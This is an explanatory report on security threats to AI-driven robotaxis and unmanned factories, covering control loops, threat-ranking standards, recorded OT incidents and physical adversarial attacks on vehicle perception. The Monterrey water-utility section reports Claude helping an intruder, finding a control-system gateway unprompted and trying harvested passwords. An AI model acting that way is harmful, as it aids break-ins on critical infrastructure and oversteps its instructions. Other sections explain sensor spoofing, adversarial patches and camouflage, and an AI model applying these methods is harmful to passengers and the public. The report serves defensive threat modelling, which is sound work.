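# Security threats to AI systems that control unmanned factories and self-driving vehicles

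## How AI controls a factory or a vehicle, and what can be attacked

Artificial intelligence now drives taxis that carry paying passengers without a human driver. In some factories, it routes parts, inspects products and tunes machines with no production workers on the floor. Securing such a system means protecting its operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or directly control physical equipment. It also means dealing with machine-learning models, which can make serious errors on inputs that look harmless to a person.

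*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks, one on a vehicle's electronics and one on what its cameras see. In 2015 hackers remotely broke into a Jeep Cherokee's electronics while someone was driving it, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2020 researchers subtly altered a roadside speed limit sign, and Tesla cars whose cameras misread it sped up by 50 miles per hour, although the researchers never touched the cars.

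### The control loop

Vehicles and plants both run on a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, estimating the state of the world, deciding and acting. In a robotaxi, one cycle goes roughly like this.

1. **Sensing.** Cameras record the scene, lidar times laser pulses to measure distance, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. A satellite receiver and motion sensors locate the car. An attacker can change the scene itself, or can spoof a sensor, which means feeding it a false signal that it accepts as real.
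2. **Perception.** Neural networks turn the raw data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Here a physical adversarial attack does its work: a change to objects, light or signals in the world, made so that the model misreads the scene. Someone with access to the training process could also plant a backdoor, behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears.
3. **Prediction and planning.** Software forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds and picks a path. The planner has no separate view of the street, so it brakes for a phantom pedestrian just as it would for a real one. False map data can mislead it too.
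4. **Steering and braking.** A controller converts the path into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The Jeep attack landed at this end of the loop. By reprogramming a gateway chip, the hackers could send instructions to the steering and brakes directly.

By then the car has moved, the sensors pick up a slightly different scene, and the cycle repeats, many times a second. An error therefore affects both the later steps in the same cycle and the cycles that follow. For example, a car that has swerved to avoid an object that isn't there starts its next cycle in the wrong lane.

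A plant's control loop is usually older and simpler at the lowest level. Sensors report temperature, pressure or flow. An industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) compares each reading with a target, the setpoint, and operates valves, motors and other equipment to correct the difference. Operators monitor and control the plant through supervisory software called SCADA. Above that, an AI optimiser may analyse past records to compute setpoints that save energy or raise output. An AI agent, a program that can act on its own and is often built on a language model, can fill the same role.

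A common correction rule in such loops is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the error (the setpoint minus the measured value), $u$ is the command to the valve or motor, and the three $K$s are constants that an engineer tunes. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The second term keeps adjusting the command until the *measured* error is zero, so an attacker who falsifies the measurement can shift the real value. Suppose somebody makes the thermometer in a reactor read 5 degrees low while the setpoint is 180. The PLC adds heat until the reading shows 180, and the reactor settles at 185. Nobody has broken into the PLC or changed its program, and every screen shows the process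 on target. A thermometer that had drifted with age would produce the same readings.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly draw a plant's networks as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued with eight other agencies.

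| Level | What sits there | What AI can do there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Nothing directly; the devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screens for one process or line | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
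| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the store of past readings | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and agents improve workflows; other models search plant and office data for threats |

The agencies' table lists potential uses alongside established ones, so it gives little indication of how common each use is. The agencies generally place predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where the language models may work on data exported from the plant. This separates a manipulated language model from equipment such as valves, but only while nothing flows back down to the lower levels. Giving an agent permission to write setpoints removes that separation, even if the network diagram still shows it.

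The stack describes mobile machines poorly. A robotaxi carries its sensors, controllers and planner on board, so an intruder who reaches its main computer has few levels left to cross.

### Advice, setpoints and actuators

How much an attacker gains by fooling a model depends on what the model can do. Some models only advise people. If a maintenance model wrongly reports that a healthy pump is failing, a technician wastes time inspecting it, but nothing happens to the pump until a person acts. CISA and its partners warn that advice can still do harm where operators rely on it so heavily that they miss whatever the model misses.

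Other AI systems change setpoints while the PLC runs the fast control loop. The PLC's limits then restrict the setpoints a deceived optimiser can apply. Within those limits, the optimiser can still move the process toward a bad state through small changes that each seem reasonable on their own.

A system is most exposed to attack when its AI drives the actuators directly, as in a robotaxi or a robot arm that learned its movements by trial and error. Neupane and colleagues describe learned controllers that grasp objects, stack blocks and screw on bottle caps. Nothing checks such a model's output before the machine moves unless the designers add a safeguard.

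In the robotaxis run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, the AI drives and humans only advise it. According to Waymo (2024), a car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request to a remote worker, but the onboard system stays in control throughout and can reject the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 from those abroad. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels more than 4 metres in 150 milliseconds, and the advice itself takes seconds, so a remote worker could not serve as an emergency brake.

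Waymo told Congress that only a US-based response team can move a car remotely, by prompting a stopped vehicle to creep forward at 3 km/h, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The company said this has never happened outside training. If the software enforces those limits, they also restrict what an intruder could do from a remote worker's screen.

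Some fleets let remote operators drive the car. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that two Chinese services, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, use this kind of teleoperation. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to Tesla's claims, cites five interventions by teleoperators in recent US crash reports. When a person can steer remotely, the radio link is part of the control loop, and an attacker who takes over the link may be able to steer too.

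### What is running in late 2026, and how unmanned it is

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that the company provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets. In China, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

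Other headline numbers need more care. Baidu (2026) reports that Apollo Go was in 30 cities and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. But those cities include London, where the cars are still being tested, as well as Dubai, where they run commercially with no driver, and autonomous kilometres are not necessarily driverless. In November, Texas had 1,507 Tesla vehicles registered for driverless operation and 1,321 from Waymo, though Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. In its own safety report, Tesla claims 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) explains that this count excludes the San Francisco Bay Area, where rides still need a safety driver.

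People still assist the cars in these driverless services remotely. In February about 70 Waymo agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and they do not watch the cars continuously. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to the website Human Progress. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses public filings to report 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter, about 4 per 100 rides or one every 200 miles. The same filings show that 47.9% of the miles were driven without a rider who might notice a problem.

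A person can take over a Waymo by hand, but it is slow. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer who had to move one during the response to a shooting took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat, then nearly a minute more to disengage the automated system and drive off. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) describes Tesla's two-seat Cybercab as open to the public in Austin and Dallas. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so an officer could not take over this way.

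"Dark factories", so called because machines need no lighting, still have some staff. In *探访"黑灯工厂"*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, 武 and 洪 (2026) describe visiting a machine-tool maker in Shenyang that has converted three workshops into dark factories. At ten at night almost nobody was in sight while driverless carts fed workpieces to more than ten large machining centres. The report also describes an ore-processing plant where robots patrol and clean around two ball mills, rotating drums that grind rock, while staff run the whole process from a control room 2 kilometres away. Because the staff control the plant over a network, the network matters to an attacker as much as the mills do.

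Infobae's *Robots de punta a punta, así funcionan las fábricas oscuras de autos* (2026) reports that a McKinsey consultant saw one section of a plant at the carmaker NIO running dark, with the human work moved to maintenance, programming and quality control. Xiaomi says its Beijing phone factory has no production workers on the floor. Business Today's *'So much to learn from China!'* repeats two output figures for that factory, a phone a second and 10 million phones a year. These are inconsistent, since a phone a second around the clock would be more than 31 million a year. Both figures describe capacity, not the number of phones actually made.

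General-purpose robots are less widely used. Four-legged robots from the Hangzhou company DEEP Robotics already work in power and industrial maintenance, but the nearly one hundred robots installed on a Geely car-body line this spring are built only for welding. Automation World's *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, which draws on talks with manufacturers about humanoid robots, identifies the technician who keeps an automated line running as the hardest job to fill. Deloitte, cited in TechRadar's *The human infrastructure behind AI-ready manufacturing*, expects people to keep doing more than 81% of manufacturing task hours. Fully unmanned factories remain rare, but some factories have unmanned sections or night shifts, where an attack could run for hours before anyone walks past.

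### Safety, security and the difference from office IT

Safety means preventing physical harm, whatever the cause, while security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems against an adversary. The two can conflict. An emergency stop that works from anywhere on the network improves safety, but an extortionist could use it to halt the production line. Locking a screen after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but in a plant it could lock out an operator while a reactor is overheating.

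If two sensors fail independently, each on one day in 1,000, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. A safety engineer may accept that risk, but the calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who can reach both sensors and make them fail together.

Office IT security practices also suit OT poorly for practical reasons. Control loops have deadlines, and a half-second delay from a security scan that would be harmless for an email can make a valve command arrive too late. Plants keep controllers for decades, and many of these controllers use protocols that cannot verify who sent a command. Installing a patch may require stopping the process, which can let molten glass solidify inside a furnace. Similarly, a car cannot safely restart its main computer while driving in traffic. Attacks on OT can also injure people, and restoring files from a backup does not undo that harm.

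### Noise, unmodelled conditions and intent

A defender of such systems usually sees an odd reading or manoeuvre rather than the attack itself, and has three quite different reasons to be unsure what it means.

Measurement noise is the random scatter in any sensor's readings. A flow meter's readings vary around the true value even when the flow is steady, and lidar in heavy rain picks up reflections from the drops. Averaging 100 independent readings cuts the scatter to a tenth, because scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Averaging does not remove a constant offset like the reactor's 5 degrees.

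Automated systems can also fail when they meet conditions they were not built for. The roads, weather, speeds or process conditions a system was built to handle are called its operational design domain. A mill's optimiser that learned from soft ore, for example, will predict badly when the ore is hard, even though nothing is broken and nobody is at fault. On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state barred the company from its freeways six days later, citing repeated incursions of this kind, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market. Only two weeks earlier, Lambert (2026) had reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the service area had grown by that much within a week. Because the domain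 can grow or shrink, any definition of normal behaviour has to change with it. Nothing in the reports on the construction zone points to an attack, but a successful attack might have looked much the same from the roadside.

Finally, it can be hard to tell whether an event was an attack. If a setpoint changes at 3 a.m. under an engineer's login, the engineer may be working late, or a thief may be using her password. A traffic cone in an open lane may have been left behind by a road crew, or someone may have put it there to make self-driving taxis stop. Better sensors do not resolve these cases, because even locating the cone to the centimetre does not show who put it there or why.

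## Deciding which attacks to plan for

No security team can defend a robotaxi or a factory against every attack, so teams start by listing possible attacks and ranking them. For vehicles, they usually follow the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) procedure in ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. A UN regulation also requires a risk assessment of the whole vehicle before it can be approved for sale. Factories use a different standard, IEC 62443.

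### From assets to treatment

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) works through the vehicle standard's example of a headlamp that dips automatically when another car approaches. The analysis runs roughly in this order.

1. List the assets, meaning whatever has value, and the property of each that needs protecting. One asset here is the message that tells the lamp to stay on. It has to arrive unaltered.
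2. Describe the harmful outcomes, which the standard calls damage scenarios. The lamp goes out at night at medium speed, and the car hits a tree.
3. Trace the attack paths that could lead there. An attacker might enter the navigation unit over Bluetooth, pass through the gateway and send the lamp's power switch a false message.
4. Rate how feasible each path is, from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same result, the easiest one usually sets the rating.
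5. Rate the impact from negligible to severe, considering safety, money, operation and privacy.
6. Combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5 and choose a treatment. The company can avoid the risk (by leaving out Bluetooth), reduce it, share it or accept it.

The standard doesn't require a particular method for rating feasibility, but it gives three examples. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes the most detailed one, which adds up points for five factors. More points mean a harder attack.

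| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built items 9 |

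A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. In the standard's example matrix, as feasibility rises from very low to high, the risk is 2, 3, 4 or 5 for a severe impact; 1, 2, 3 or 4 for a major one; and 1, 2, 2 or 3 for a moderate one. The risk for a negligible impact is always 1.

The two simpler methods are a poor fit for robotaxis. Breier and Hou show that both rate every attack needing physical access as very low, regardless of the hardware. Using an open debugging port to extract a key shared by the whole fleet gets the same rating as extracting a key from a tested security chip. Robotaxis spend the day in public, often empty, so physical attacks deserve closer assessment.

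### A worked ranking for a robotaxi

The table scores three attacks on a robotaxi fleet. In the last row, the attacker takes a spare driving computer and uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt the check that rejects unauthorised software. The attacker then copies out a key that every car in the fleet shares. The points for that row come from Breier and Hou. The other points are illustrative judgements of the kind a team would have to make.

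| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total and feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project a false image that the cameras take for real | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15, medium | Severe | 4 |
| Put a traffic cone in the lane to strand the car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, high | Moderate | 3 |
| Use a pulse to defeat the software check and steal the fleet's key | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 27, very low | Severe | 2 |

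If somebody publishes a working procedure for the pulse attack, the next attacker will need about a week instead of months. The time points then fall from 17 to 1, and the total falls to 11. Feasibility rises to high, and the risk goes from 2 to 5. The attack moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top even though the cars haven't changed.

The new score still assumes that the attacker can get a spare computer. That is easy for a mass-market car but may not be for a robotaxi if the operator owns every unit. If the attacker must take the computer out of a taxi and put it back unnoticed, the window of opportunity is rated difficult, which adds 10 points. The total is then 21, which makes feasibility low and the risk 3, the same as for the cone.

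For cases like this, Breier and Hou recommend assuming that hardware does not resist an attack until there is evidence that it does, which here means scoring the attack as if the procedure were already public. They also recommend dealing with easier attack routes first. If an open debugging port exposes the same key, closing it comes before any expensive test with pulses. Giving each car a different key also limits the damage, because breaking one computer no longer compromises the fleet.

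The score for the projected image is just as debatable. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) rated dozens of published camera attacks using the standard's categories. It rated most attacks with stickers or printed objects as low risk, largely because they needed inside knowledge of the model or special equipment. It gave several attacks with projectors or lasers a 5, the highest value, because they needed no inside knowledge and worked from metres away. Its criteria did not include elapsed time. Leaving that out of the table would cut the projection attack's total from 15 to 11 and raise its risk from 4 to 5.

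### A worked ranking for a dosing line

For example, an unmanned line might dose chlorine into drinking water. An AI optimiser chooses the setpoint, a programmable logic controller (PLC) runs the pump, and an analyser measures the chlorine. A safety instrumented system can stop the pump. It is separate equipment that shuts down a process that crosses its limits, whatever the main controller does.

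Under IEC 62443, the team first divides the plant into zones, groups of equipment with the same security needs. The zones here could be the office network, the supervisory level with SCADA and the optimiser, the control level with the PLC and analyser, and the safety system. The connections between zones are called conduits, and a supplier's remote maintenance link counts as one. The team then sets a target security level for each zone and conduit, based on the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means. Level 3 covers attacks that use sophisticated methods and skills specific to control systems, and Level 4 covers such attacks by people with extensive resources and strong motivation.

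Zones and conduits make attack paths easier to trace, because an intruder starting in the office has to cross a conduit to reach the pump. IEC 62443 does not prescribe a points scale, so the table uses the one for vehicles, with impact extended to include harm to people who drink the water. All the scores in the table are illustrative.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total and feasibility | Impact | Risk |
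|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware in the office makes the operator shut the line for weeks | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8, high | Major | 4 |
| Crude commands to a PLC left open to the internet stop the pump | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4, high | Moderate | 3 |
| Falsified chlorine readings cause an overdose without an alarm | 17 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 36, very low | Severe | 2 |

The impact of the crude commands is rated moderate on the assumption that the safety system works and the attacker cannot reach it. If the safety system shares a network with the PLC, the same attacker may be able to disable it, which raises the impact to severe and the risk from 3 to 5.

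Two catalogues from MITRE, a US non-profit, help a team find attacks it has missed. ATT&CK for ICS lists techniques used against industrial control systems, such as changing a controller's program. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning training data. Going through both for each zone would add at least one attack to this list, in which someone tampers with the stored readings used to retrain the optimiser.

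### Why the list is never complete

Catalogues of attacks list what people have already done or demonstrated, but new situations keep arising on streets and in factories. Just 20 yes-or-no features of a street scene, such as rain, low sun or a bus alongside, give more than a million combinations, even before distances and speeds vary. Ten valves that can each be open or closed give 1,024 arrangements. Timing also matters, since opening a drain valve may be harmless during cleaning but dangerous during production.

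There are far fewer harmful outcomes than ways to cause them, which makes planning easier. A chlorine overdose can start with a forged reading, a stolen login or an attack nobody has thought of, but an independent limit on the pump guards against all of these as long as the attacker cannot reach the limit itself.

The feasibility scores are also partly guesses about attackers. If a team estimates that the first pulse attack on the robotaxi would take four weeks, the total is 14 and the risk is 4. Changing the estimate to five weeks raises the time points from 4 to 17, which brings the total to 27 and lowers the risk to 2. Nobody can estimate an unknown attacker's schedule that precisely. Breier and Hou also cite criticism from within the car industry that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" in very different ways.

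The five factors also leave out motive. Putting a cone in the road is about as easy as an attack can be, but the points don't reflect whether someone will do it once a year or once a day.

### What real attackers have done

Records of past attacks give some idea of motive. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counts 57 deliberate cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The count includes attacks that hit only office computers if production stopped as a result. It is based on public reports, so the real number is certainly higher, and 65% of those reports give too little detail to tell how the attack affected operations. Ginter works for Waterfall, which sells OT security hardware, but the report lists every incident so others can check the count.

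Peterson (2026) reviewed the 57 incidents on that list in *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*. Ransomware accounted for 23, hacktivists for 11 and nation-states for three. The other 20 had an unknown or other cause, and Ginter and colleagues think most of the unknown ones were ransomware too. Peterson warns against using percentages with numbers this small. For example, the reported doubling of nation-state and hacktivist attacks was a rise from 7 to 14.

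These incidents support the top two places in the dosing line's ranking. An attack that looks like ransomware closed Jaguar Land Rover's UK factories for more than a month and cost the British economy an estimated $2.5 billion. Hacktivists opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam through controls exposed to the internet. Neither attack required deep knowledge of the process being controlled.

The OT security company Dragos (2026) reports that ransomware affected 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025, with attacks up 64% on the year before. Peterson's count of ransomware incidents with physical effects fell from 45 to 23. Both trends can be right because Dragos also counts attacks with no publicly reported physical effect.

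Dragos also found attackers studying how plants work. From March to July 2025, a group it calls KAMACITE scanned the equipment of entire control loops in the US, including operator screens, motor drives and meters. Another, VOLTZITE, extracted configuration files and alarm data and looked for conditions that would shut down a process. The scans and stolen files show that attackers are preparing, but an attacker can know what triggers a shutdown without knowing how to cause an overdose that no alarm detects. Dragos researchers quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* therefore go beyond the evidence when they call this reconnaissance the removal of "the last practical barrier" between having access and causing physical harm.

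*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA in August 2026, describes similar preparation. The attackers search for Siemens PLCs that are exposed to the internet or poorly protected. They then use AI to write scripts that pass for ordinary monitoring tools but can read and change a PLC's memory and program. The targeted models include controllers built for safety functions, so operators cannot assume that a plant's safety system is out of reach. The agencies think the activity is probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and they describe no physical damage from it.

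The agencies say that AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the lesson is still to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. This works against scripts written by AI as well as by people, because either kind has to reach a controller to attack it. The agencies give largely the same advice, which includes taking PLCs off the internet, patching them and restricting who can program them.

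### Is process knowledge still scarce?

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* presents attackers' lack of process knowledge as the main barrier to sabotage. Sending a command to a controller is easy, but few intruders know which command will break the machine. In one of the article's examples, an intruder at an Israeli food plant set valves so that liquid refrigerant flooded the compressors and destroyed them.

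The article contrasts this with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants. Its makers apparently wanted to raise chlorine levels and pressure, but the code meant to do this only added text to a file, and the malware deleted itself before reaching that code. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) traces the self-deletion to a bug in the check of the victim's location. ZionSiphon is an awkward example for the article's argument because its makers had picked a dangerous target and were stopped first by a programming error, which AI is good at fixing.

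An intrusion at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, gives the best evidence so far of what AI adds to an attack. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the intrusion based on more than 350 recovered files, most of them scripts written by AI. An unknown attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office to the plant's control systems and identified it as a valuable target, although nobody had told it to look for such systems. It then studied the supplier's manuals, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems' network.

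Dragos concludes that AI gave the attacker no new OT capability but made OT easier to find for someone already inside the office network. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, written for water utilities, adds that AI lets more people target OT. Claude recognised a gateway, which is different from knowing how to harm the process behind it, and it never saw that process. Help Net Security therefore overstates what happened when it argues that Claude supplied exactly the knowledge that had been scarce. Still, the intrusion ended in February, and newer models are much more capable, so it does not show what an attacker could do with AI today.

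Katell Thielemann, an analyst at Gartner, told TechTarget that anyone determined enough can now learn about control loops, because AI can absorb technical drawings and process manuals from public sources. Her claim is convincing for general knowledge, such as how chlorine dosing works, but less so for the details of one plant, such as its alarm limits or which pump a given address controls. Those details are often in private files, though attackers steal such files too. Dragos reports that a group it calls AZURITE took network diagrams, alarm data and process information from industrial companies.

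AI could change the dosing line's ranking. Suppose it lets one proficient attacker do within a month what used to take several experts half a year. For the falsified readings, the time points fall from 17 to 4 and the expertise points from 8 to 3. This lowers the total from 36 to 18 and raises the risk from 2 to 4, level with ransomware. If the attacker already has the plant's private files, the 7 points for knowledge also disappear. The total falls to 11 and the risk rises to 5, which puts the falsified readings first.

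A plant with AI in its control loop should plan for that last case. No attacker is publicly known to have used AI to carry out such an attack from start to finish, but the separate pieces (stolen plant data, general process knowledge and AI-written tools for PLCs) already exist.

### Attacks on driving models outside research

Planners have hardly any record of real-world attacks on what a car perceives. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues wrote that the evidence was limited to theory and to experiments in laboratories and controlled environments, but they expected that wider use of automated vehicles could quickly change this. Driverless fleets are much larger now, but there is still no well-documented public case of a criminal or hostile state fooling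 a driving model with a physical adversarial attack.

People have interfered with robotaxis in simpler ways. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The activists were exploiting the cars' cautious design, rather than causing them to mistake the cone for something else.

Attackers have also interfered with the navigation of other vehicles. Ginter and colleagues describe two ships that ran aground, one in the Red Sea and one near a Russian port, after someone jammed or falsified their satellite positioning signals. Robotaxis use satellite positioning too, though they can check it against their cameras, lidar and maps.

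The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a projected image made a car brake unnecessarily, the image would be gone by the time anyone looked, and the operator might record the event as an ordinary perception error. A team therefore has little basis for estimating how often such attacks happen, but it can measure how easily they would work on its own cars.

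## Testing whether a vehicle's perception can be fooled

A team needs two kinds of test to find out whether its cars can be fooled. A component-level test checks one model, for example by seeing whether the sign detector misses a stop sign with a sticker on it. A system-level test checks whether the car then drives through the junction without stopping. Researchers have published far more component-level results, because testing on photographs costs less than testing cars on closed roads. The two kinds of test often give different results. In the largest test on production cars, attacks succeeded about one-eighth as often as the original papers would suggest.

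### What the attacks exploit

When an image changes slightly, a neural network's score for "stop sign" changes by roughly a weighted sum of the changes in pixel values. Suppose an image has 150,000 values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.001. Random noise that shifts each value up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out and moves the score by about 0.004. An attacker who knows which weights are positive can shift every value by the same amount in the harmful direction and move the score by 1.5. A model can therefore cope well with sensor noise and still fail against a deliberate pattern, so passing a test with random noise is poor evidence that it resists attack.

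A printed patch can completely change the appearance of a small area, though a passer-by may take it for graffiti. In a hiding attack, a patch on a real stop sign pushes the detector's score below the threshold for reporting a sign. In an appearing attack, a poster makes the detector report a sign that isn't there. Small edits to a real sign can also fool the system. In the 2020 Tesla test, a strip of tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3 in "35", and the camera system read 85.

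In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the vehicle's model and can calculate a pattern that fools it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no copy, but can calculate the pattern on a similar public model and hope it also fools the vehicle's. This can work because networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar features. Testers also need to check the model itself for backdoors and, if it is built on a language model, for whether written text can sway its driving.

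Camouflage spreads the pattern over a whole vehicle so that, unlike a patch on the boot, it stays visible when a camera views the car from the side or any other direction.

Daylight can wash out projected light. A 3,000-lumen projector that lights two square metres adds 1,500 lux, while a sunny afternoon supplies 25,000 or more. Projection is therefore mainly a threat at night, at dusk and in tunnels. An attacker can also use infrared light, which people can't see but many image sensors detect. A good infrared-blocking filter over the lens removes most of this problem, but a camera designed for night vision may not have one.

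Lidar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, and spoofing exploits this with false pulses. An echo from an object 30 metres away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 133 nanoseconds, the software records a point at 20 metres, and enough such points form an obstacle. Strong false returns can also hide a real object by drowning out its echoes. Some lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which tends to scatter the false points so that they don't form a shape.

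Car radar usually sends a wave whose frequency rises steadily, and it calculates distance from the difference in frequency between the outgoing wave and the echo. A transmitter that imitates the wave with a chosen delay can create a false object and give it a false speed. The attacker has to match the radar's timing closely, so varying the wave makes spoofing harder.

Satellite positioning also depends on timing, and a one-microsecond error corresponds to 300 metres. The real signals are extremely faint on the ground and the civilian format is public, so a nearby transmitter can imitate and overpower them. A sudden jump in position is easy to notice, but a slow drift looks much like ordinary sensor error.

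Attackers can also disturb the camera hardware. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulate two such attacks in *AD²*. One uses sound waves to shake the image stabiliser until the picture blurs, and the other uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the picture.

### Why distance, angle and light defeat attacks

A pattern calculated for one photograph usually stops working when the camera moves. Attackers therefore optimise it over many views at once, a method called expectation over transformations:

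$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[L\big(f(t(x,\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

$x$ is a scene, $\delta$ is the pattern, and $t$ is a random change in distance, angle, brightness or blur. $f$ is the model, $y^*$ is the output the attacker wants, and $L$ measures how far the model's output is from $y^*$. The attacker's software draws some random views, works out how to change each pixel of the pattern to reduce the average $L$, makes a small change and repeats.

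A good average can hide views in which the pattern fails completely. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, deal with this by optimising for bad conditions as well:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\ L$$

The inner step searches for small changes to the background, $\delta_b$, and to the other inputs, $\delta_s$, that make the pattern work as badly as possible. The outer step then improves the pattern under those conditions.

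Optimising an attack pattern can't restore detail that the camera doesn't record. Sun and colleagues used a simulated camera whose picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 110 degrees. In that picture, a standard American stop sign is about 51 pixels wide at 10 metres and 10 pixels wide at 50 metres. At 50 metres the camera doesn't capture the pattern's fine detail, so the pattern needs both coarse features that work from afar and fine ones that work up close.

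How well camouflage works depends on viewing distance and angle in ways that are hard to predict. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a detector found a camouflaged car in simulation, using average precision, a score on which 1 is perfect. The overall score for a normally painted car was 0.618. From one direction, the camouflaged car scored 0.001 at 40 metres but 0.641 at 15 metres, where the camouflage apparently did nothing. Each figure comes from only 40 scenes, so some of the difference may be chance. Even so, a moving car is seen from many distances and angles, and the attacker can't limit these to the ones at which the camouflage works.

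Light changes the colours of a printed patch. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* that simulated daylight bleached their patches so badly that the team switched off lighting effects on them. An attacker can't do that on a real street, so the attack would probably work less well there than in their simulation.

### Thirty attempts on production cars

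The best evidence on cars that people can buy comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four recent models whose cameras recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. To keep the makers anonymous, they list the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, one of which is a decoy they did not test.

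The team rebuilt three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because nobody had released the code. They calculated each attack using two public detectors, which gave six patterns per type of sign, and stuck the printed patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which gave five pairings of car and sign and 30 combinations of pairing and pattern.

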